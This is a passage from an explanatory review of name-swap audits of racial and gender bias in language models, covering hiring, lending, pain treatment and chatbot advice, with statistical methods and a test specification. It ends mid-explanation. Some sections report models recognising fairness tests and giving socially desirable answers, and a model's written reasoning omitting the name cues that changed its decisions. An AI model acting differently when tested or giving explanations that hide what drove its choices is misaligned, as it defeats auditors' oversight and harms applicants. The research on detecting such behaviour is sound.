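A long list of full names can contain fewer independent examples than names. Bone and colleagues used the names from Kline, Rose and Walters, and argue that with about 500 names per group, an association unrelated to race or gender is unlikely to explain their results. But each group's list combines only 19 first names with 26 surnames, and the two white lists use the same surnames, as do the two Black lists. If a model responds mainly to first names, the number of independent examples per group is closer to 19 than to 500.

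The tester can account for repeated names by averaging the results for each name and treating those averages as the data, or by using a statistical model with a separate term for each name. Gaebler and colleagues used such a model and found that individual names had only small effects and that the estimated differences between groups hardly changed. Gao and colleagues' additional checks account for repeated postings but not for repeated names.

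### The first tests of language models

The first widely cited results, from 2023 and 2024, differed. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. One version of the prompt stated the person's age, race and gender. Another stated the age and used a name to imply race and gender. Claude 2 tended to favour women and people who were not white, and did so more strongly when the prompt stated race and gender directly.

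Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, found the opposite when they asked GPT-4 and other models for advice involving a named person, such as on negotiating the purchase of a car or predicting an election. Across 42 prompt templates, the advice was less favourable for names associated with women and racial minorities, and least favourable for those associated with Black women. Including a relevant number in the prompt could counteract the difference. This suggests that names matter more when a model has little other information, and a full résumé provides much more than a one-line question.

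In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had models write emails telling named applicants whether they had got a job, and counted the acceptances and rejections. Much of the text that models write contains no such decision to count. The models accepted white applicants more often than Hispanic applicants in many settings. White men had the highest acceptance rate overall and Hispanic men the lowest, but the order of the groups changed with the wording of the prompt.

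Together, these tests show that names can affect the output of language models. But none of them gave the model a real job application, and the models are now old, so the tests are a poor guide to what a résumé-screening tool would do.

### New names on real teaching applications

Gaebler and colleagues used their 801 real applications to test 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, so each model rated 6,408 versions. They expected the test to detect differences of about 0.1 points on the 1-to-5 rating scale.

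The models generally rated women higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white applicants. These differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the highest cutoffs. In the first version of the study, which covered eight models, the racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models than in the others.

The researchers then varied the test on GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt by translating it into another language and back, removed the interview transcripts, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. They also told the model to follow the EEOC's anti-discrimination guidelines. The same general pattern appeared each time, which is good evidence that the result didn't depend on one particular prompt, at least for GPT-3.5 and this type of job.

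Mixtral 8x7B failed to give a usable rating in about 26% of cases, and it failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian names than for white names. The other ten models failed in less than 2% of cases. An analysis that drops cases without a usable rating misses any harm the failures would cause in practice. If an employer's software rejected every applicant without a valid score, Asian applicants could do worse than white applicants even if their average rating was higher.

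### A reversal between older and newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each model, they compared 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. The model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview.

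GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, returned a yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, which is close to the gap among human employers in the Kline experiment. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Two of the nine results were weak enough that they might be due to chance, given that the researchers tested 14 models.

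The paired formulas show where these results come from. A positive gap favours white names:

| Model | Split pairs | Gap (percentage points) | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,396 | +2.12 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,643 | −3.01 | −12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 547 | −0.67 | −6.9 |

For GPT-3.5, 953 pairs favoured only the white name and 443 only the Black name. Gemma's gap is less than a third as large, but its answer changed with the name in only 2.3% of pairs, so the gap is still far from what chance would produce. Llama's answer changed in 15% of pairs, but many of those changes went in opposite directions and cancelled out, so the gap alone doesn't show how often names matter.

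Results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 other models tested for gender favoured women, and the largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. The other two showed no significant difference.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. Their data support this for their own task, but their older generation is a single model, and other studies don't fit a simple division by date. Gaebler and colleagues found that a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 gave higher ratings to women and minorities. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2, which dates from 2023, favoured women and people who were not white. So the task, the answer format or the exact version of a model can matter as much as its age.

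Newer experiments also disagree with one another. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a test with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. A study that reported only the average racial gap might miss this disadvantage, because an advantage for Black women could offset it. In a mortgage lending experiment by Bowen and colleagues, models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, according to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*.

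The wording of a job advertisement can change which racial group gets higher scores. When the advertisement used inclusive language, most of the models in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) scored non-white candidates higher than white ones, by up to 2.03 points. When it used subtly exclusionary language about fitting in, a Mistral model scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower. These prompts stated the candidate's race, so a test using names might give different results.

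### No clear effect in pain management

American doctors have long given minority patients less treatment for pain than white patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. The study gave models descriptions of patients in pain and asked for a pain rating from 0 to 10 and a decision about opioids. The patients were of four racial groups and two sexes, and the prompt either stated each patient's race and sex or signalled them with a name. The study covered 24 configurations of 17 models.

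Young and Matthews compared each group with white men, making 1,386 comparisons. None showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the total number of comparisons. When they corrected within each configuration separately, six differences were statistically significant. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race, not from the name-swap prompts.

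On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points, and the researchers could rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point in every comparison. This is evidence that any effect on pain ratings is small. The opioid results are less conclusive. In a smaller study of four models and six cases, the name-swap test could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 4 to 10 percentage points in recommendations for a strong opioid. Every racial gap that Gao and colleagues found in hiring was smaller than that. Results from the 50 clinician-written cases were more precise, but still could not rule out gaps of one or two percentage points in most comparisons. The two audits are therefore more compatible than the labels "reversed bias" and "no bias" might suggest.

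The smaller study also shows that when a test uses very few names, a single name can create most of an apparent difference between groups. It used two names for each combination of race and sex, and the white men were called Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, and nearly all of the gap came from Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher on average than his, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be partly due to chance.

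They also measured how often an answer changed when the prompt stayed the same. One Mistral model reached different decisions about strong opioids in 16% of pairs of identical prompts, and in 19% of pairs where the patient's identity differed. Without the 16% baseline, a reader might take the 19% as evidence of serious bias.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. On the clinician-written cases, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose for a white man ranged from 6% with one model to 93% with another. Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered test of hiring, lending and medical triage, which the next section discusses, also found no name effect that remained significant after correction.

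### Does post-training overcorrect?

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of ordinary text, which produces a base model. In a second stage, called post-training, they train it further on selected examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. Gaebler and colleagues suggested that the advantages they found for women and minorities came from post-training meant to correct bias. On this account, a base model picks up prejudice from its training text, and post-training overcorrects for it.

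One way to test the idea is to compare base models with their post-trained versions, as Bone and colleagues did for ten models. In each prompt, they described a vacancy and two candidates and asked which one to interview, varying the name and graduation date of one candidate. They covered 76 occupations and made 121,600 calls to each model. On average, post-training shifted choices towards Black and female names by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

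The racial shift comes almost entirely from two models. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4 chose candidates with Black names 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than those with white names. Afterwards the gaps were −0.2 and +1.0 points. When Bone and colleagues left these two models out, the average shift was close to zero. Post-training removed nearly all of the two models' bias against Black names, which looks like successful correction rather than overcorrection. Gender is a better example of overcorrection. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 already favoured women by 3.3 points, and post-training increased this to 9.8. Without that model, the average shift towards women falls from 1.1 to 0.5 points but remains statistically significant.

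*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found a much more consistent effect, but its résumés stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. The 20 post-trained models tested chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. In ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training increased both advantages about fivefold. By comparison, an analysis of 169 experiments on human employers in several countries found that Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses.

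Much of the fivefold increase in the effects of race and gender may reflect models becoming better at using all the information in a prompt. The base models barely responded to anything in the résumés, including qualifications, and a model that chooses almost at random can't show much bias. Post-training also made the models roughly three to five times as responsive to qualifications. Greater responsiveness would not explain why the effects favour women and Black candidates, but the base models already leaned slightly that way.

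Post-training also did not help every disadvantaged group. In the matched pairs, it made the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. Bone and colleagues found that it made models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older candidates, and that eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. These results suggest that post-training did not simply teach models to favour protected groups.

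Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the published post-training data of one model family, Olmo 3. Among 110,295 examples about safety, those containing arguments for a group's equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race. This is consistent with models favouring the groups whose equality their training data emphasise, but it is a correlation in one model family. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bone and colleagues tested the idea directly by removing those examples, repeating the post-training and running the name-swap test again.

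## When name-swap tests can be trusted and when they mislead

A name-swap test supports a conclusion about an employer's tool only if the names signal the intended group to the model and little else, and the test uses the same prompt, answer format and kind of application as the employer. If the test finds no difference, it must also have been able to detect one large enough to matter. Many published tests fail to meet at least one of these conditions, which may explain some of the disagreement among them.

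### What a name signals

*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of 336 American first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names that people associate with the same race and gender. A tester who changes Emily to Lakisha may therefore also change how rich, educated or foreign the applicant seems.

The evidence that names signal class is especially strong. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports about 152,000 judgements of 1,000 full names from five surveys. On average, respondents guessed that people with Black and Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. In one survey that also stated the person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black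 names in a lower class, but the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university. Class associations may therefore matter less in a hiring test, because a résumé states the applicant's education.

Applicants still lose interviews when a name effect comes partly from class, but the tester can't attribute all of the effect to race. Testers can choose names that people rate alike on class, but such names are scarce. In Crabtree and colleagues' largest survey, most white names were rated higher on class than most Black names. Black names that are more common among highly educated families are also harder to recognise as Black, so matching names on class can weaken the racial signal. It may be better to include names from across the class range in each racial group and check whether the model's answers vary with class within a group.

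A name can also be too weak a signal of race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models a user's first name and asked them to infer the user's race, with "unknown" as a possible answer. For distinctively Black names, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 did so 5% to 11% of the time. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, both models answered correctly 99% of the time. Gaebler and colleagues had better results with full names selected for a strong signal.

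Asking a model what race a name suggests is an imperfect check, because a model that answers "unknown" may still respond to the name. But a name-swap test can miss an effect when the model doesn't reliably recognize the race a name is meant to signal. In salary advice, GPT-5.2's recommendations differed by about $1,239 when grouped by the race the model inferred, but by only $238, which chance could explain, when grouped by the race the researchers meant to signal.

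### Whether race can vary on its own

Some scholars object to the logic of paired tests. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that these tests treat race as something an experimenter can apply to otherwise identical people. Most academics say they believe that racial categories are products of history, including slavery, segregation and immigration law. On this view, that history affects what qualifications people obtain and how others interpret them, so two people cannot differ in race and be identical in every other relevant way. An experiment can vary only the signs of race, such as a name, and she considers it a mistake to equate those signs with race. She concludes that deciding whether an action is discriminatory also requires a moral judgement about the social practices behind it.

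Other scholars have tried to redefine what the experiment varies. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceived race instead of actual race. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, describe race as a collection of elements, some of which an experimenter can change.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that the experimenter manipulates a signal for race, not race itself. He compares this with testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see how much less buyers offered. The label affects the price only because such labels reliably indicate authenticity outside the experiment. Similarly, changing a name is informative because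 names reliably indicate race outside the experiment.

This reply is enough to defend a name-swap test if the tester claims only that the model responds to a signal of race. It doesn't support claims about the total effect of race on someone's chances. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also dispute the legal meaning of the result, challenging the common assumption that an effect of perceived race is the same as disparate treatment.

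### The format of the question

Earlier studies that disagreed about the direction of bias usually differed in their models, applications and answer formats all at once. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of answer format. The benchmark contains 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, each under a name that signals one of four races and one of two genders. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

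The direction of the racial gap depended on the format. In individual ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions below white claimants, equivalent to dropping one place in one of every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions lower, a difference that chance could explain, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants. The reason someone needed money had a much larger effect than race. Claimants whose hardship had an external cause received $469 more on average than those who had caused it themselves.

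In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications or cases from each field and put 40 full names on each. Five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba answered 40,726 requests in total. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. The main test, chosen before any data was collected, was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants changed direction between ratings and rankings.

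They found no reversal. The gap differed between the two formats by 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). They had also planned 36 comparisons: three racial contrasts and one gender contrast in each format and field. Chance alone would make about two of these significant at the usual 5% level, so they applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons. None remained significant after the correction.

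Black applicants' ratings were still 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, and both confidence intervals lay just above zero. These results are compatible with a small advantage in the same direction as Lukk's but about half the size. When two of the models were run with reasoning turned on, Black applicants' advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, though the researchers describe this result as exploratory.

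The yes-or-no hiring decisions are less conclusive than they look. The shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Taken at face value, that interval excludes gaps as large as those Gao and colleagues found. But each racial group had 600 decisions, so 0.2 points is about one decision, and all the decisions concerned the same 12 résumés. If few of those résumés were borderline, changing the name could rarely have changed the decision.

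The two studies also differ in ways that make it hard to say why only one found a reversal. According to Vohra and Ravikiran, the earlier audits forced models to rank candidates in strict order, while theirs allowed ties. When they ran Lukk's original appeals on their own five models, both main effects had the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may be specific to charitable appeals or to forced rankings, but these data can't show which.

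### When "no difference found" means something

A test may find no difference because its detection floor, the smallest difference it can reliably detect, is too high. In Vohra and Ravikiran's original hiring rankings, the floor was 0.251 positions, nearly four times the penalty that Lukk found for Asian claimants, so the test could easily have missed a penalty of that size.

Another check is a planted control, in which the tester adds a disparity of known size and sees whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their triage rankings:

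| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in the rankings. Their analysis clearly detected the two larger ones but couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Because the disparities were planted, this control tests only the statistical analysis. It doesn't show whether the models associated the names with race, which the researchers acknowledge they didn't measure.

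Stronger evidence comes from an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, which should be the smallest difference that would matter, and checks whether the data exclude anything larger. By convention, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. This requires:

|estimate| + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The left-hand side is the equivalence bound, the largest effect that remains plausible. Vohra and Ravikiran used margins of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, both taken from Lukk's results. For hiring ratings, the bound was 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The lending and triage ratings were more precise, and their bounds also fell within the margin.

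For hiring rankings, the first bound was 0.174 positions, far outside the margin. The researchers then had the models rank 600 more sets of applications, for a total of 750. The new estimate was 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, giving a bound of 0.052, which rules out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found. The finding is somewhat weaker because they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, but they disclosed this and had fixed the margin beforehand.

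They didn't collect extra rankings for lending and triage, where the standard errors were 0.047 and 0.083 positions. Even an estimate of zero would have produced bounds of about 0.08 and 0.14, both outside the margin. So a ranking penalty of the size Lukk found remains possible in those two fields.

A margin borrowed from an earlier study is suitable for checking whether that study's effect generalises, but it may not be the smallest difference that matters to applicants. In their study of pain ratings, Young and Matthews used a margin of one point on a 10-point scale, based on how much improvement is clinically important to a patient with chronic pain. They considered this generous for measuring bias and also reported tighter margins. An employer could start from selection rates. If the group with the higher selection rate is selected 20% of the time, a gap of 4 percentage points reaches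 the four-fifths threshold, so a sensible margin would be well below 4 points.

### List position, forced choices and unbalanced samples

The order in which candidates appear can affect a ranking as much as their names do. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of different applications, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects was too uncertain to show that position matters more.

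Vohra and Ravikiran placed each racial group in each position equally often, so that position could not create a racial gap. An employer's software might instead list candidates alphabetically, in which case a preference for the first candidate would favour any group whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet. A tester should use the employer's ordering to measure outcomes, and rotate the order to measure the effect of names.

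Forcing a model to choose between résumés can have a large effect on the results. In *Beyond the Name*, nine models compared versions of a résumé that differed only in a section about community activities and interests. When the prompt prohibited ties, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and the ratio of selection rates in comparisons with an Anglo candidate was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

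The paper calls the 0.39 ratio spurious, which is reasonable for a tool that scores candidates separately or permits ties. But if an employer's tool must choose one of two near-identical candidates, the ratio could describe what happens to applicants. The tester therefore needs to know whether the employer's tool forces a choice.

Unbalanced samples are a more ordinary problem but can be just as misleading. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether rewording their rating instructions would change the results. With one new wording, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points relative to white applicants. However, the schedule had mistakenly assigned Black names to résumés that averaged 2.96 under the original wording, and white names to résumés that averaged 3.39. When the researchers gave every résumé the same number of names from each group, the apparent effect fell to 0.01 points. Their main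 experiment had avoided this problem because every name appeared on every résumé, but a smaller follow-up can easily lose that balance.

### When a model recognises the test

The purpose of a test is fairly obvious when a prompt shows the same application under four names. In Lukk's experiment, the typical model always divided the money equally when the appeals differed only in the race signalled by the names. When each claimant had a different story, it did so only 2% of the time. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the gender gap from $25 to $102.

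Lukk offers several explanations. The models may identify the prompt as a test and give the socially desirable answer, or they may have learned to give that answer to prompts that resemble bias tests in their training data. They may also divide the money equally because the appeals are identical, which is the correct response. Lukk notes that models rarely divided the money equally when otherwise identical appeals differed in the cause of the hardship. But the cause is arguably relevant to how much help someone deserves, so this doesn't show that equal division is specific to race and gender.

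Vohra and Ravikiran included a better comparison, in which four copies of an application had names from a single group and differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The models ranked all four candidates equally every time, as they did when only race varied. This supports the explanation that models rank the applications equally because they are otherwise identical. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the models recognized an audit, because they also tended to identify the hobby comparisons as fairness tests.

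To measure recognition, the researchers showed each model its own earlier request and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias". In the other, it answered in its own words. The table gives the share of ranking requests that the models identified as fairness tests:

| Applications in the request | Multiple choice | Own words |
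|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, differing only in a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different, with names from different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The last row is a placebo because those requests contained no demographic comparison, so the 74% figure shows that offering "fairness" as an option leads models to choose it. The open question is therefore more informative, and the answers to it suggest that varying the applications hides the test's purpose well. When a request contained only one application, no model described it as a fairness test in its own words, which is reassuring for ordinary name-swap tests because they usually present one application at a time.

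A placebo would also help in interpreting Lukk's $121 gap. That figure averages the size of each model's gap and ignores its direction, so random differences can only increase it. Prompts with varied stories produce more random differences than prompts in which nearly everyone gets the same amount, so some of the increase from $36 to $121 may be noise. Vohra and Ravikiran's placebo sets measure how large a gap the design produces when there is no racial difference to find, but Lukk's prompts included no such placebo.

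### Adding a realistic hiring context

A test with a simple prompt can also miss a name effect that appears with a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real IT résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts gave little other context, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

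The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompts. With Meta's text, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the realistic prompts, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference.

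Other details of the prompt also mattered, so a tester can't assume that a result from one prompt will hold for another. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This may be because a stricter standard changes which résumés are borderline.

The models' explanations did not reveal these gaps. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either one, so an employer can't rely on reading a model's explanations to find a name effect.

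These findings don't contradict those of Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested newer models but used instructions a few sentences long and included no information about an employer. Their results provide little evidence of how those models would respond to a company's full prompt.

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gaps by editing the models' internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for invented scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and white people. The difference between the averages gave them a direction associated with race, and they found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model processed a résumé, they adjusted its activations as follows:

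*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction for race or gender, scaled to length one, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The edit moves every activation to that midpoint along *u*, so an activation's position in that direction no longer indicates either group.

In the four edited open-weight models, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that uses a proprietary model over the internet would have to rely on the developer to make it.

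### Clues that a name swap leaves unchanged

A name swap doesn't change other clues to an applicant's background, such as dialect. As Lukk recounts, Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models expressed positive attitudes towards African Americans when asked directly, but highly negative ones when dialect was the only clue to race. Training on human feedback seemed to widen this difference.

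The models in that study are now old, but later work confirms that dialect and names can give different results. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models. They signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, conversation history or explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two of these cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Names usually produced small gaps, while dialect and explicit labels often produced larger ones.

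A dialect gap isn't necessarily a response to race, because translating a request into African American English also changes its grammar and reading level. OLMo 2, an open model, never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Such an effect resembles disparate impact, because the model penalises or rewards a writing style that is more common in one group.

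Most résumés contain little dialect, but transcripts of video interviews may contain a lot. A name swap would leave the dialect in both versions of a transcript. To test for the dialect's effect, a tester could write the same answers in two dialects and have a fluent speaker check them. A third version, in standard English at a similar reading level to the dialect version, would help separate the effect of dialect from the effect of simpler language.

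Résumés can reveal a candidate's ethnic background even without a name. The résumés in *Beyond the Name* had no names and listed English as the only language, but some mentioned activities that suggested an ethnic background. All the models identified the background every time when the clues were explicit, but only 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when they were subtle. The clues seemed to have little effect on scores, which differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale between minority and Anglo candidates.

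Applicants who use a language model to write a résumé may unknowingly add clues to their gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. After explicit references to gender were removed, a text classifier could still predict gender well from résumés by ChatGPT and Gemini, and moderately well from those by Qwen 3. The classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing German from Turkish backgrounds.

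Clues other than names can also affect decisions. Karvonen and Marks removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates from two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges differ in prestige and other ways, but the edit to the models' internals reduced the gap even though the researchers had derived that edit from other text. This suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race. A tester can study such clues by swapping them separately from names.

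The job advertisement is another part of the prompt that a name-swap test usually holds constant. Besides the racial differences described earlier, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that models gave women lower scores when an advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Words about cooperation partly reversed this. The job titles changed along with the wording, for example from regional director to patient care coordinator, so the wording may not explain the whole effect. The paper also found that stating the candidate's group directly was the main cause of the differences. An employer can avoid these uncertainties by testing its tool with its own advertisements.

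### Specification for a defensible test

1. Use the employer's actual prompt, advertisements, model settings, answer format and cutoff. Test realistic applications, including plenty of borderline ones.
2. Use dozens of full names from each group, covering a range of social classes. Check that the model associates them with the intended group, and analyse the results by name as well as by application.
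3. Put names from every group on the same applications, and check this balance again in every smaller sample.
4. If the tool compares candidates, rotate their order and use different applications within each request. Include placebo requests in which all the names come from one group.
5. Repeat some identical requests to measure how often the answer changes by chance.
6. Before collecting data, choose the main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter. Collect enough data to detect it, and confirm this by planting a disparity of that size.
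7. Report the estimate with its confidence interval, and the share of unusable answers for each group. Claim that there is no meaningful difference only if the result passes an equivalence test.
8. Test other clues, such as colleges, community activities and dialect, and report each result separately.
9. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the type of job changes.

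## Testing answers that contain no decision

Language models mostly give people advice, summaries or conversation. A chatbot that helps two users with their cover letters selects neither of them, so there is no selection rate to compare. A tester must first define an adverse outcome, a feature of the answer that leaves the user or the person described worse off. The tester can then count or average that feature and compare the results across names, as in any other paired test.

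### Choosing an adverse outcome

| Adverse outcome | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A less favourable number, such as a lower suggested salary | Advice that could cost the user money | Advice without numbers, and whether the user follows it |
| Refusal | A complete lack of help | Help that is vague or wrong |
| Lower quality | Errors, omissions and unclear explanations | Equally good answers that steer people towards different careers |
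| A shorter answer | A possible lack of effort or detail | Whether the extra words are useful |
| A harmful stereotype | Steering and demeaning assumptions | Harm that fits no familiar stereotype |
| A less positive tone | Coldness or discouragement | Bad advice in a warm tone |

Numbers in a model's answers are the easiest to analyse, and Haim and colleagues relied on them in their tests of advice. The refusal rate is the closest measure to a selection rate, because each user either gets help or doesn't. Assessing quality or stereotypes requires judgement, which testers now usually leave to a second model.

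The choice of measure can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that varied the candidate's gender (two groups) and ethnicity (six groups) but kept work history, education and skills the same. Acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, each model estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The male versions received average salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher in all ten combinations of model and role. But the recommendations described the female versions more warmly, and were very slightly more positive about them in nine of the ten combinations. A tester who measured only salary would report a bias against women, while one who measured only tone might report a small bias in their favour.

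The name explains only part of the salary gap. The versions also differed in their descriptions, with adjectives such as "empathetic" in female versions and "decisive" in male ones. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. A male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's salary estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models, and the senior expert's by 2.0% in one. Male-coded descriptions raised both estimates in all four models, by 1.0% to 2.9%.

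The applicant's gender by itself explains almost none of the difference in wording. The models mostly repeated words the researchers had put into the résumés. The word "strong", which the researchers had inserted only into male versions, made up about two-thirds of the adjectives classed as assertive. When only the name, title and pronouns changed, one of 16 estimates for warm or assertive adjectives was statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the stereotype.

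An open-ended test needs a baseline because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. GPT-4o-mini's top-five job lists for male and female versions had an average overlap of 0.37 or less, where 1 means identical, which could be mistaken for a large gender effect. In a separate check on eight résumés, the overlap was 0.53 between male and female versions and 0.52 between two answers to the same prompt. At least in that model, most of the variation in job titles seems to be random.

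### Swapping names in real chats

The best-known test of ordinary conversation is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which studied fairness towards the person using the chatbot rather than a person whom the chatbot evaluates for someone else. ChatGPT can learn a user's name from a stored memory or a profile the user writes. At the time, it had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats.

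The researchers collected 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT subscribers had sent up to January 2024 and removed personal information. A model sorted the requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. The researchers then generated new answers to each request as if users with different names had sent it. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message.

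A second model, GPT-4o, compared pairs of answers to the same request without seeing which answer belonged to which name. It labeled whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to whom. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, to cancel any bias toward the answer listed first.

One request asked for projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks education half the time for everyone. By chance, 25% of pairs will contain an education answer for the woman and an engineering answer for the man, and another 25% will contain the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate:

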